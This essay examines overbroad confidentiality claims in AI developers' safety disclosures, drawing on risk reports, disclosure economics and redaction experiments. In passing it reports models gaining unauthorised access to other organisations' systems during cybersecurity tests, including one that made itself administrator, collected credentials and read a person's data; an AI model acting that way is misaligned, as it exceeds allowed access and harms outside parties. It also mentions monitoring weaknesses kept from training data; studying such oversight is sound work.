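# Overbroad Confidentiality Claims by AI Developers and the Credibility of Their Safety Disclosures

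## What AI developers disclose about safety and why they withhold some of it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publish documents about the dangers of their models and the safeguards they have built around them. A safety disclosure is any such information that a developer gives to the public, a regulator or an outside evaluator (a person or body independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims). Developers also withhold information by cutting passages before publication (redaction) or leaving a subject out entirely. They often give a reason, such as that a rival would copy the information, a thief would exploit it or the law forbids its release. A confidentiality claim is an assertion that some information must stay secret, together with the reason given.

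Many confidentiality claims are sound. A claim is overbroad when it covers more information, more audiences or more time than its stated reason justifies, but outsiders generally can't tell from a redacted paragraph which kind of claim was made. This matters because they have few other sources of information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended an approach of "trust but verify", but every redaction reduces the information available for verification.

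### The documents and their readers

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Twelve companies had one as of December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Most of these frameworks name capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and commit the company to stronger safeguards when a model gets close to one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is an example.

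A developer publishes a system card with a particular model to report the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early one, with sections on disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity, weapons proliferation and other risks.

Risk reports are newer and are published on a calendar schedule instead of with each model release. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. A risk report presents an argument, with evidence, about how much danger the models pose. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

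In a 2026 incident report, Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first scan of the test transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access. The company found a fourth incident, from January, in that set and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

The public gets the published version of these documents, but outside evaluators often get more. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6. Such access comes with conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

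Regulators and other public authorities fall between the two, and their powers vary by jurisdiction. In a letter of 10 August 2026, several members of the US Congress complained that Anthropic had disclosed some information about the incidents but had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A follow-up letter from Casar's office listed the questions Anthropic's reply had left unanswered, including what the models' reasoning traces showed.

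Most of the difficulty with publishing safety information arises because competitors read it too. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that each audience wants different information for a different purpose, so a developer or legislature can give each one a different version. Treating disclosure as all or nothing rules out that option.

### What counts as a trade secret

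The ground that developers can stretch furthest is the trade secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, sets out the two requirements that the various American doctrines share:

1. The information must actually be secret. The firm must treat it as secret, for example through security measures and confidentiality agreements, and the public must not already know it.
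2. The information must have commercial value because it is secret, so that a competitor who got hold of it would destroy some of that value.

Almost anything can qualify as a trade secret if it meets both conditions. In an AI company, the obvious candidates are the training methods and the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Hattingh adds architecture, training data, the amount of computing power, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. A failed experiment can be a trade secret because a rival who learns of it saves the cost of repeating it.

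Trade secret protection can also cover safety tests. Hattingh describes a developer with a new and very efficient testing procedure that any competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply fully with a disclosure law that exempts trade secrets. Even the fact that a company has achieved some capability can qualify as a trade secret, if the company guards that fact and its rivals would gain from knowing it. Developers don't always withhold such facts. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic revealed in its August risk report that it had an unreleased model more capable than its then-leading Mythos 5.

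The second requirement seems to exclude a bad test result unless it teaches a rival something. The developer may lose customers if the result comes out, but embarrassment is different from competitive value. In practice, this limit is rarely enforced. A firm often learns whether its information qualifies only when somebody argues the point in court, and until then, as Hattingh notes, it has every incentive to act as though the information does. Cofone and Strandburg cite earlier work by the legal scholars Charles Graves and Sonia Katyal, who observed companies learning that they can stall a request for merely awkward information by calling it a "trade secret".

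### The grounds for withholding, at their strongest

Anthropic lists its reasons for redacting risk reports in unusual detail: legal obligations (export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties), intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. A serious case can be made for each, though Anthropic explicitly leaves the list open-ended.

The argument for protecting trade secrets is that developers spend a great deal to find out which methods work, and rivals could read about those methods for free. Forced publication would most hurt the developers that had learned the most, and it might also discourage companies from writing candid internal reports. Cofone and Strandburg, who are sceptical of most secrecy claims, accept that exposing real trade secrets can harm society by reducing innovation. Anthropic (2025) made a modest version of the trade-secret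 argument in its pilot risk report, saying that it redacted commercially sensitive text where no commensurate public benefit justified revealing it. This wording at least commits the company to weighing the public benefit of disclosure against commercial sensitivity.

Security is a separate matter, because the harm from a stolen model would not fall on the developer alone. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards. According to Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that it had delayed the initial training of a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the model and its intellectual property. A company that sells usage by volume gives up real money with such a delay, which is some evidence that it believes in the threat.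 On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes its security controls only at a high level, so as to inform readers "without compromising our defenses". (Whether secrecy really improves security is a question with a long record in government.)

In AI, this reason for withholding information also extends to the models themselves, which may read what developers publish. According to the blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic left certain weaknesses in its internal monitoring out of the public August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The blog calls this reasonable but still a notable gap in transparency.

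Some information would help a person cause harm even if every system were secure. For example, a detailed account of how testers got a model to assist with a pathogen is close to a set of instructions. The argument for withholding such information is that a developer can publish it later but cannot withdraw it once published, and one malicious reader among a million may be enough to cause harm.

When national security law or export controls prohibit disclosure, the developer has no choice but to withhold the information. A confidentiality agreement is a weaker justification because the developer chose to sign it. A partner that shared data or test materials in confidence would have a fair complaint if the developer broke the agreement, and fewer partners would help in the future. But how well the agreement justifies withholding information depends on the developer's reasons for accepting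 its terms.

Withholding information can protect the privacy of people who never dealt with the developer. According to Infobae's account of the same filing, in one of the 2026 incidents an early version of a model found a password, made itself administrator of another organisation's system, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. Publishing the full raw logs would expose that person again.

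### The GPT-4 technical report

The field's best-known blanket confidentiality claim, which predates most of these documents, appears in OpenAI's long technical report of March 2023 on its new model, GPT-4. In one sentence, OpenAI withheld all further details of the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, "or similar". It cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, but did not specify which reason applied to which item. On these topics, OpenAI disclosed little beyond the fact that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback.

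OpenAI planned to give further details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Other researchers had to work without those details. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a study from the same month, had to rely on two assumptions to estimate the model's size, which OpenAI had not disclosed. It first applied the scaling laws that OpenAI said it had observed, which implied a model needing about 28 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, some 60 times what had been available for GPT-3. The study judged that implausible, assumed a different kind of architecture, and arrived at an estimate of roughly 1.1 trillion parameters.

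Anthropic, at least, has since moved from using one sentence to cover everything it withheld to marking each redaction, briefly explaining why where it can, and giving some outside evaluators a fuller copy.

### Four ways a claim can be too broad

A confidentiality claim can be too broad even when the reason for it is valid, as when the reason covers three sentences but the developer removes the whole page. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, published by The Next Web, reports that Anthropic redacted one incident in full in its August 2026 risk report, although Claude, the company's own model, had reviewed the text and argued that an abstracted version could have been published. A developer's model is an unusual source, and its opinion doesn't settle whether the full redaction was justified, but Claude had read the passage, which the public had not.

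A developer can also give the wrong reason for withholding information. When Jeremy Kahn of Fortune asked about the secrecy around GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said the main reason was competition and that safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023). His account does not fit well with a report that listed the two reasons side by side. The reason given matters because a commercial secret becomes less important as rivals catch up, and a regulator can usually see it without harming anyone, whereas truly hazardous information may need to be kept from nearly everyone permanently. Readers who mistake a commercial secret for a hazard will also misjudge how dangerous the model is.

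The third form of overbreadth is withholding material from an audience that could safely see it. The need to keep a monitoring weakness out of search indexes justifies keeping it off the web, but not withholding it from an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic did not use it that way. The incident logs are a harder case because in August 2026 Anthropic was assembling transcripts of the tests to share with METR, and in the same month the Office of Rep. Casar was protesting that the company had not released the logs. There may be a good reason for the difference, since the logs held other people's credentials and an agreement that binds METR does not bind a member of Congress. But that would justify limiting lawmakers to a confidential viewing or an edited copy, not withholding the logs from them entirely.

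Last, a confidentiality claim can have no end date. OpenAI's 2023 sentence gave no year or event after which GPT-4's size would stop being sensitive. The redaction rules in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* require Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists, but they set no date for reviewing it. A rule with no review date treats all redacted information as if it will stay sensitive for a long time, though some of it won't. A gap in monitoring no longer needs to be secret soon after the company closes it, and a training recipe loses value as the field advances, but a method for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

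### Credibility and usefulness

Overbroad confidentiality claims can make a disclosure less credible and less useful. A disclosure is credible if readers should believe what the developer asserts, and useful if they can check it, compare it with another company's figure, or change a decision because of it. Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei was referring to credibility when she wrote of the company's claims of progress, in the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

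A disclosure can be credible and still be of little use. In 2026 METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access that the public did not have. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says at the start that, except where the text notes otherwise, none of the additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. For a reader who trusts METR, this statement largely answers the suspicion that the worst findings were redacted, but it provides no data for checking the conclusions. The reader has to rely on the evaluator's word, and the value of that word depends on the evaluator's freedom to speak. A developer's right of veto weakens this assurance somewhat even if it is never used, because a vetoed review might leave no public trace. Jurkovic and colleagues say they expect different terms to govern future reviews.

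OpenAI claimed that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from much smaller models. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The claim may well be true, and the published chart shows GPT-4 on the fitted curve. But OpenAI measured the loss on an internal codebase that outsiders did not have, and it rescaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Readers therefore cannot test the fit or apply it to any other model.

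Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity incidents was useful because it identified the cause as a configuration error, which had left models connected to the internet when they should have had no access. Other developers could look for the same error in their own tests. The incident count was less reliable. Anthropic found three incidents in a first review of 141,006 runs, and the Office of Rep. Casar asked what those runs had covered and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents. There was a fourth. Anthropic's admission that it had missed this incident is evidence of its honesty, but it also shows that an honest company can publish a wrong number that nobody outside it can correct.

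Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls a risk report "significantly redacted" when a reader of only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. If such a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer, who also judges the redactions. Below that threshold, significant redaction does not require outside review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request a review of any report. The trust did not request one for the August report, and Zvi Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the trust decides whether a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text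 and can object if they think the public version is inadequate.

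## What readers infer from withheld information: theory and experiments

When a developer redacts a passage of a risk report, readers have to guess what it said. A sensible guess depends on why developers usually redact. The missing text is probably alarming if most of them are hiding something, but probably not if most have a good reason. Economists have studied this kind of guess since the early 1980s, usually in cases where buyers judge sellers or investors judge companies. Psychologists and political scientists have since tested how people respond to silence, redactions and secrecy labels, and the responses often don't match the theory.

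### Why silence should be bad news

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's on warranties and product quality and Paul Milgrom's on good and bad news, contain the basic result, which economists call unravelling. Suppose many AI developers have run the same safety test, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (very safe). Each developer wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible. Publishing the score costs nothing, and readers can verify any score they see, so a developer can withhold its score but can't misreport it.

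1. Suppose readers begin by assuming that a silent developer is average, with a score of 1/2. Every developer that scored above 1/2 then gains by publishing.
2. Only developers below 1/2 are still silent, and their average is 1/4. Readers who realise this lower their estimate of a silent developer to 1/4.
3. Now every developer between 1/4 and 1/2 gains by publishing too, which brings the average of the silent ones down to 1/8.
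4. Each further round halves the estimate again, until the only developer with no reason to publish is one that scored 0.

Readers who see where the process ends can skip the rounds and treat silence as the worst possible news from the start. Developers who expect this will publish at once. If this worked in practice, no government would need to require disclosure, because developers would disclose out of self-interest.

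Developers do stay silent about many things, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. There are several candidates:

- Readers know that the developer has a result. In practice they may not know whether it ever ran the test.
- Readers can verify what the developer publishes. Often they can't, as with OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss. A score that nobody can check is only an assertion, and a developer with a worse model could assert the same thing.
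- Every developer wants its model to look safe. But a test of a dangerous ability is also a test of ability, and a developer that is trying to impress investors may not mind a frightening score in cybersecurity.
- Publishing costs nothing, and nothing prevents it. This is the assumption that confidentiality claims dispute.
- Readers draw the right conclusion from silence, which is a question for experiments.

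### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if disclosure costs the firm something, for example because rivals can use the information. A firm with mildly good news then withholds it, because the improvement in its reputation isn't worth the cost. Investors know this, so they no longer assume the worst about a silent firm.

The size of the effect can be calculated for the safety test above. (The figures here and in the examples that follow are original calculations based on the economists' ideas, and do not come from their papers.) Let c be the cost of publishing, in the same units as the score, and let v be the score that readers assign to a silent developer. A developer with score x publishes if x − c is greater than v. Developers with scores below v + c therefore stay silent, and their average score is (v + c)/2. If readers are right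 on average, v = (v + c)/2, so v = c, and every developer with a score below 2c stays silent. With a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth stays silent and readers assign them a score of 0.1. Above a cost of 0.5, nobody publishes.

This secrecy is fairly benign because the cost is real, readers know how large it is, and they judge the silent developers correctly as a group. But the result changes if developers can exaggerate the cost. Suppose the true cost is 0.05 but developers have persuaded everyone that it is 0.2. Readers then assume that silent developers average 0.2, and every developer scoring below 0.25 prefers to stay silent. These developers actually average 0.125, so readers overrate them.

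Such an exaggeration would be hard to keep up for long if readers paid attention. Readers who believed the cost was 0.2 would expect no developer to publish a score below 0.4, yet some would publish scores of 0.3. But only about a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks, and no two run quite the same tests, so readers could take a long time to notice the mismatch.

### When some developers can't publish

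In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, investors don't know whether a manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and hope investors think he has no news. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the model further in 1988. The same reasoning applies to a developer that can't publish a result because of an export control or because the details would help someone build a weapon. Outsiders can't distinguish that developer from one that merely claims to have a reason for silence.

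Suppose a share q of developers has a genuine reason for silence that is unrelated to their scores. Call these developers bound and the rest free. Readers know q but can't tell which developers are bound. A free developer publishes if its score is above v, the score readers assign to silent developers. Otherwise, it stays silent and gives the same excuse as the bound developers.

The silent developers are then a mixture. The bound ones make up a share q of all developers and have an average score of 1/2. The free ones with scores below v make up a share (1 − q)v and have an average of v/2. If readers are right on average, v has to equal the average of the mixture:

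v = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)v × v/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)v]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives (1 − q)v² + 2qv − q = 0, and the positive solution is

v = √q / (1 + √q)

The share of all developers that stay silent is q + (1 − q)v, which simplifies to √q.

| Developers with a genuine reason (q) | Developers that stay silent | Share of the silent that are free to publish | Score readers assign to silence |
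|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 4% | 20% | 80% | 0.17 |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 64% | 80% | 20% | 0.44 |

If a quarter of developers are bound by confidentiality, half of all developers stay silent, and half of the silent ones do so by choice. Readers assign the silent developers a score of 1/3, though the bound ones average 1/2. If only 4% are bound, a fifth of developers stay silent, four fifths of them by choice, and readers assign them a score of 1/6.

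When nobody checks confidentiality claims, a few valid ones can therefore hide many low scores. When q is 4%, four free developers stay silent for every bound developer, and when q is 1%, nine do. Readers judge the silent group correctly on average, so any reputation the free developers gain by staying silent is lost by the bound developers. When q is 25%, for example, readers credit every silent developer with a score of 1/3, although the silent free developers average 1/6 and the bound developers average 1/2.

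Narrowing the permitted grounds for secrecy can hurt developers that still have a genuine reason for it. Suppose a legislature removes most of the grounds, so that the share of bound developers falls from 25% to 4%, but still nobody checks the excuses. Readers benefit because developers stay silent much less often. But a developer that is still bound is worse off than before, because readers now value its silence at 1/6 instead of 1/3. If the excuses were checked, for instance by outside review, readers could tell bound developers from free ones. They would then value the bound ones at 1/2, and the free ones could no longer pass as bound, so unravelling would start again among them.

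The same arithmetic can apply to the passages of a single document. Suppose a risk report has 100 findings, 25 of them sensitive, and the developer can stretch its reason for secrecy to cover any of the others. If readers judge each missing finding by the average of all the missing ones, the developer will withhold the 25 sensitive findings and the 25 worst of the rest, so half of what it withholds will have no valid reason for secrecy.

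The result also depends on readers knowing q. In AI they mostly don't, and developers are the main source of information about how often secrecy is necessary. If readers believe that 25% of developers are bound when the true figure is 4%, they value silence at 1/3. Every free developer with a score below 1/3 then stays silent. This brings the silent share to 36%, and the silent group's real average score is about 0.20. So developers with something to hide benefit from a general belief that safety information is usually too sensitive to publish, even if they never make a specific false claim.

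### When the reason for secrecy depends on the result

The weakest assumption in the worked example is that the reason for secrecy is unrelated to the score. A finding that a model gives real help with a pathogen is both bad news and dangerous to publish, whereas a finding that the model is useless to a terrorist can go in the system card. Even if every developer honestly withholds only results that are hazardous to publish, the withheld results will therefore be worse than the published ones. Readers can reasonably infer danger from a redaction made on hazard grounds without assuming that the developer is dishonest.

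Trade secrecy could make withheld results better than average. A developer with an unusually good safeguard has the most to lose from showing how it works, and it may be unable to report a strong result convincingly without revealing the method.

To see how much this matters, keep the share of bound developers at a quarter overall but let it vary with the score. In the hazard case, the chance of being bound falls in a straight line from 50% for a score of 0 to nothing for a score of 1. In the trade-secret case it rises from nothing to 50%. Solving for v in the same way as before gives these figures:

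| Reason for secrecy | Average score of bound developers | Developers that stay silent | Share of the silent that are free to publish | Score readers assign to silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the score | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Hazard (worse scores more often bound) | 0.33 | 40% | 37% | 0.26 |
| Trade secret (better scores more often bound) | 0.67 | 60% | 58% | 0.39 |

Claiming a hazard already suggests bad news, so fewer free developers use that excuse to hide poor results. Bound developers who claim it lose little, because their results really are worse than average. Claiming a trade secret suggests better results, so more developers use that excuse, and those with real trade secrets lose the most. Their results average 0.67, but readers estimate them at 0.39.

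The straight lines are arbitrary, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. Readers of real disclosures probably still need to know which reason applies to which passage, because the two reasons call for different guesses. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left this unclear, so readers couldn't make either guess properly. The calculation also suggests that a developer would rather label a bad result a trade secret than a hazard, although a hazard label may impress some readers by making the model sound powerful.

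The models also cover little of what happens before there is a result. A developer that expects a bad score can skip the test and truthfully say it has nothing to disclose. If the published document leaves a subject out, readers can't tell whether the developer never ran a test or ran it and suppressed the result. A blacked-out entry in a table removes at least that doubt, which is an argument for rules like Anthropic's that require the company to disclose the existence of each redaction.

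### Readers who trust silence too much

No published experiment seems to have tested what people conclude from a redacted system card or risk report. The available experiments concern abstract games, government documents and foreign policy, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports the most direct test of unravelling, a laboratory game in which a sender with private information chooses whether to disclose it to a receiver. The receiver then acts on the information or its absence. The experimenters also asked both players what they believed, to distinguish mistaken beliefs from bad decisions based on correct beliefs.

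Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. This produced some unravelling, but it stopped early because many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information. These receivers' stated beliefs showed the same error as their actions. Senders seem to have understood this, since their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more.

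This contradicts a central part of the theory. Silence persists in the models of Verrecchia and Dye because there is sometimes a good reason for it, whereas Jin and colleagues found that it persists because readers are not skeptical enough. A small change to the worked example shows the effect of credulity alone. Suppose no developer has a genuine reason for silence, but a share n of readers naively treats any silent developer as average, while the rest reason correctly. If developers care about the average opinion of all their readers, that average is n/(1 + n) for a silent developer. With half the readers naive, it is 1/3, and a third of all developers stay silent without any excuse. With a fifth naive, it is 1/6. These match the values that readers assigned to silence when 25% and 4% of developers had genuine reasons, so naive readers can raise the average opinion of silent developers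 about as much as genuine secrets can.

Jin and colleagues note that receivers were too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback". A receiver who regularly learns what was withheld can work out that it tends to be bad. Readers of AI safety documents rarely get such feedback, because most redacted text never becomes public. When it does, it is usually after an incident or through a journalist, which gives readers an unrepresentative sample. The public therefore reads these documents under conditions similar to those in which receivers stayed too trusting.

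However, the people who read a risk report closely are not much like players in a short game. Many are researchers, reporters or competitors who are paid to be suspicious, and one sceptical reader can warn thousands of others. Evidence from redacted company filings, where investors have money at stake, is a better guide to how professionals behave. A column on the economics site VoxEU recommends that policymakers help ordinary customers understand "the sound of silence". For AI, that could be as simple as listing the tests that other developers report and a given developer omits.

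### Black boxes and suspicion

Readers can see from the black boxes in a redacted document that somebody removed something, whereas receivers in a disclosure game see nothing when the sender stays silent. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) tested whether the boxes themselves make people more suspicious.

They used the crash of TWA Flight 800, which exploded shortly after leaving New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Official investigators blamed a fuel tank explosion. A persistent conspiracy theory holds that the US Navy accidentally hit the plane with a missile and the government covered it up.

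The first experiment, in spring 2014, had 2,524 participants, whom the researchers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read a balanced paragraph about the crash and the missile theory. The researchers then split them at random into three groups:

- One group read three government documents supporting the official account: a radio transcript, a summary of the radar evidence and the conclusions of the accident report.
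- A second group read the same documents with black boxes added. The boxes covered only blank space, so both groups saw exactly the same words.
- A control group read recipes from a 1930s cookbook.

All three groups then rated five statements about the crash and the investigation, such as that the US military had shot the plane down. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 6, where higher numbers mean more belief in a conspiracy. The group with clean documents averaged 2.32 and the group with black boxes 2.52, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. The control group averaged 2.60. Compared with the recipes, the clean documents clearly reduced belief in a conspiracy, but the documents with boxes had no statistically significant effect.

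Among participants who read clean documents, 18% scored on the conspiracy side of the scale's midpoint, compared with 24% of those whose documents had redaction boxes and 26% of the control group. Inattention doesn't explain the difference between the two document groups, which spent almost the same time reading (287 and 285 seconds).

One objection to the first experiment is that it gave participants no reason for the redactions. In August 2015 Nyhan and colleagues repeated it with 2,515 new participants and told the redaction group that the government had removed details of airline procedures and military operations to protect aviation safety and national security. The redactions still raised belief in the conspiracy, from 2.35 to 2.50. But this time even the redacted documents lowered belief compared with the control group, which was at 2.64.

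| | Clean documents | Documents with black boxes | No documents (recipes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief, no reason given (2014) | 2.32 | 2.52 | 2.60 |
| Average belief, security reason given (2015) | 2.35 | 2.50 | 2.64 |
| On the conspiracy side of the scale, 2014 | 18% | 24% | 26% |
| On the conspiracy side of the scale, 2015 | 20% | 24% | 29% |

The two experiments do not clearly show whether giving a reason helps. In the regressions that Nyhan and colleagues report, the boxes raised belief by 0.19 points without a reason, cancelling about 70% of the documents' effect, and by 0.14 points with one, cancelling about half. But each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, so the difference could easily be chance. The experiments also took place more than a year apart with different people. A proper test would assign the reason at random within one experiment. In the worked example,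 a believable reason should raise the value of silence considerably. A fairly plausible reason made no clear difference here, which is at least a little awkward for the theory.

The researchers expected the redaction boxes to matter most to people already inclined to see conspiracies, but they found no such pattern. The effect was clearest among less suspicious participants in the first experiment and leaned slightly the other way in the second, and neither difference was statistically reliable. A developer therefore can't assume that its redactions bother only people who would have distrusted it anyway.

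Nyhan and colleagues explain the effect by a rule that ordinary people apply: "If a document is redacted, then the government must have something to hide." This is close to the inference in the unravelling argument, but people on average drew it much more weakly than the theory predicts. In every group, the average was well below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, although more people scored above the midpoint when they saw redaction boxes.

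The redaction boxes reduced how much the visible text reassured people. They therefore lowered the credibility of the parts that the government (or, by extension, a developer) had fully disclosed. But the redacted documents didn't leave people more suspicious than the recipes did in either experiment, so these results give a developer no reason to withhold a risk report rather than publish a redacted one.

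The effect for AI could be larger or smaller. Nyhan and colleagues consider their result a likely lower bound, because the redaction boxes in their experiment hid nothing, while real redactions remove information that might have persuaded readers. They also expected that press coverage focused on the redactions could add to suspicion, but did not test this. However, they studied a conspiracy theory that had no credible evidence behind it and concerned an event nearly two decades old, and their participants were younger than the general population. People may also already discount what AI developers publish because these companies have a product to sell, in which case redactions would reduce trust less.

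The most useful experiment on overbroad claims is one that Nyhan and colleagues suggest for future research. It would vary the reason given for the redactions to see whether people become more suspicious when the reason seems weak or out of proportion to the amount of text removed. They also propose varying the number and placement of redactions. Without such a study, it's unclear whether the public punishes an overbroad claim any more than a narrow one.

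Players in the disclosure game were too trusting when information was missing, but readers became more suspicious when they saw black boxes marking what was missing. A developer that marks every redaction may therefore lose more trust than one that quietly leaves the subject out, even though marking is more honest. This is only a guess, because it compares two very different experiments and nobody seems to have tested it directly. If it is right, developers will have an incentive not to mark redactions voluntarily, and requiring every developer to mark them would remove the disadvantage.

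### Secret information that looks better

In some experiments, secrecy makes information look more credible. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three such experiments on US foreign policy and concludes that people use secrecy as a rule of thumb for judging the quality of information.

In the first experiment, 97 Americans on Mechanical Turk evaluated four politicians seeking office in other countries. The participants gave more weight to information about the candidates when it was secret than when it was public.

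The second experiment used two real documents from 1995 on whether the United States should try to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, the State Department document supported intervention and the National Security Council document opposed it. The researchers told some participants that the State Department document had been classified at the time, and told others that the National Security Council document had been. Each document was therefore described as secret to some participants and public to others, which separates the effect of the label from the quality of the documents. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports average ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11.

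The difference is about half a point. When a reader of Richey's blog asked how close the result had come to missing statistical significance, the reply gave a p-value of 0.24. That must be a mistake, possibly for 0.024, because the same reply called the result significant at the 0.05 level. The effect is worth taking seriously but not large, and no other group appears to have published a replication.

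The third experiment is the most relevant to AI developers. Participants again rated a National Security Council document more highly when it was secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions when those were based on secret information. If this carries over to AI developers, a developer may gain some credit by saying that it based its decision to release a model on confidential evidence, which is the opposite of what unravelling predicts.

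The contrast with the Flight 800 experiments may partly reflect what participants were able to read. Those in the second and third experiments could read the secret document, so they took the label as a sign that they were seeing something special. The Flight 800 participants saw boxes marking information they weren't allowed to read. Outside evaluators and employees who read an AI developer's unredacted risk report most resemble the first group, and they might rate its evidence a little too highly because it is confidential. The public, which reads the redacted version, is more like the second group. The analogy is loose, because an evaluator who spends weeks testing a developer's claims has much better information about their quality than a label on the cover provides. One of Richey's readers wanted the experiments repeated with politicians and the leaders of intelligence agencies, and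 it would be worth repeating them with evaluators too.

People can also react to hints about secrets they will never see. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues that when unnamed officials selectively reveal foreign policy secrets, the public infers that the policy is succeeding and becomes more willing to support the use of force. A developer that mentions encouraging internal results without publishing them may be relying on a similar inference. Under the unravelling argument, readers should doubt such hints, because a developer with good results would have published them.

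People disagree about whether the secrecy heuristic is a mistake. Two of its discoverers wrote in The New York Times, after the revelations about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, that people inflate the value of information simply because it is secret. A commenter on Richey's post who signed as Dick Heuer objected that a preference for secret information is a bias only if the information is no better. Intelligence agencies spend heavily to collect secrets, and a classified report on an event might well be more accurate than a newspaper's.

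Another commenter suggested, in what seems the best answer, that favouring secret information may be a useful habit because secrecy has usually gone along with reliability or timeliness, but that the habit will mislead people once officials label too much information secret, for example by "erring on the side of caution". Overuse has the same effect on the excuses in the worked example. A confidentiality label is informative when developers apply it narrowly, and each overbroad use makes it less informative, both to readers who respect it and to those who distrust it.

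### The reason given for secrecy

In the theory, the reason for secrecy matters only because of what it implies about the hidden content, but people also judge whether the reason is legitimate. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a survey experiment in which respondents read about governments negotiating in secret, with a randomly assigned justification for the secrecy. Respondents generally disliked secrecy, but they were more willing to accept it if the talks involved sensitive information or secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less willing if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

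This result is compatible with the second Flight 800 experiment, in which a security reason did not remove the suspicion, because the two studies measured different things. Respondents can accept that a government is entitled to withhold sensitive details and still suspect that the hidden details are bad. Similarly, a good reason may persuade the public to accept an AI developer's redactions without restoring public confidence in what the rest of the document says about the model.

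The study of negotiations also suggests that developers have an incentive to give a respectable reason for secrecy. If people accept secrecy that protects sensitive information but reject secrecy meant to avoid criticism, a developer that wants to avoid criticism will say the information is sensitive. Readers can't punish this unless they find out, whereas the researchers told the respondents in the experiment the true reason.

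When people do find out, the damage may spread beyond the party responsible. Maxey and Butler (2025) argue in *Documents and democracy* that the abuse of classified documents undermines confidence in democratic institutions generally, as well as approval of the president involved. Similarly, one AI developer's false hazard claim could make readers doubt every other developer's hazard claims, including the true ones. In the worked example this spillover is automatic, because readers see only silence and assign all of it the same value. It should be weaker with real companies, since readers can remember which ones misled the public. But even a developer with a clean record can't prove that its redactions are justified without showing somebody the redacted text.

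## What the laws let developers withhold, and who can check

Developers alone used to decide whether anyone outside the company could read a redacted passage. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that require developers of the largest models to make safety disclosures. All of these laws let developers withhold some information from the public, but they differ widely on who else may see it.

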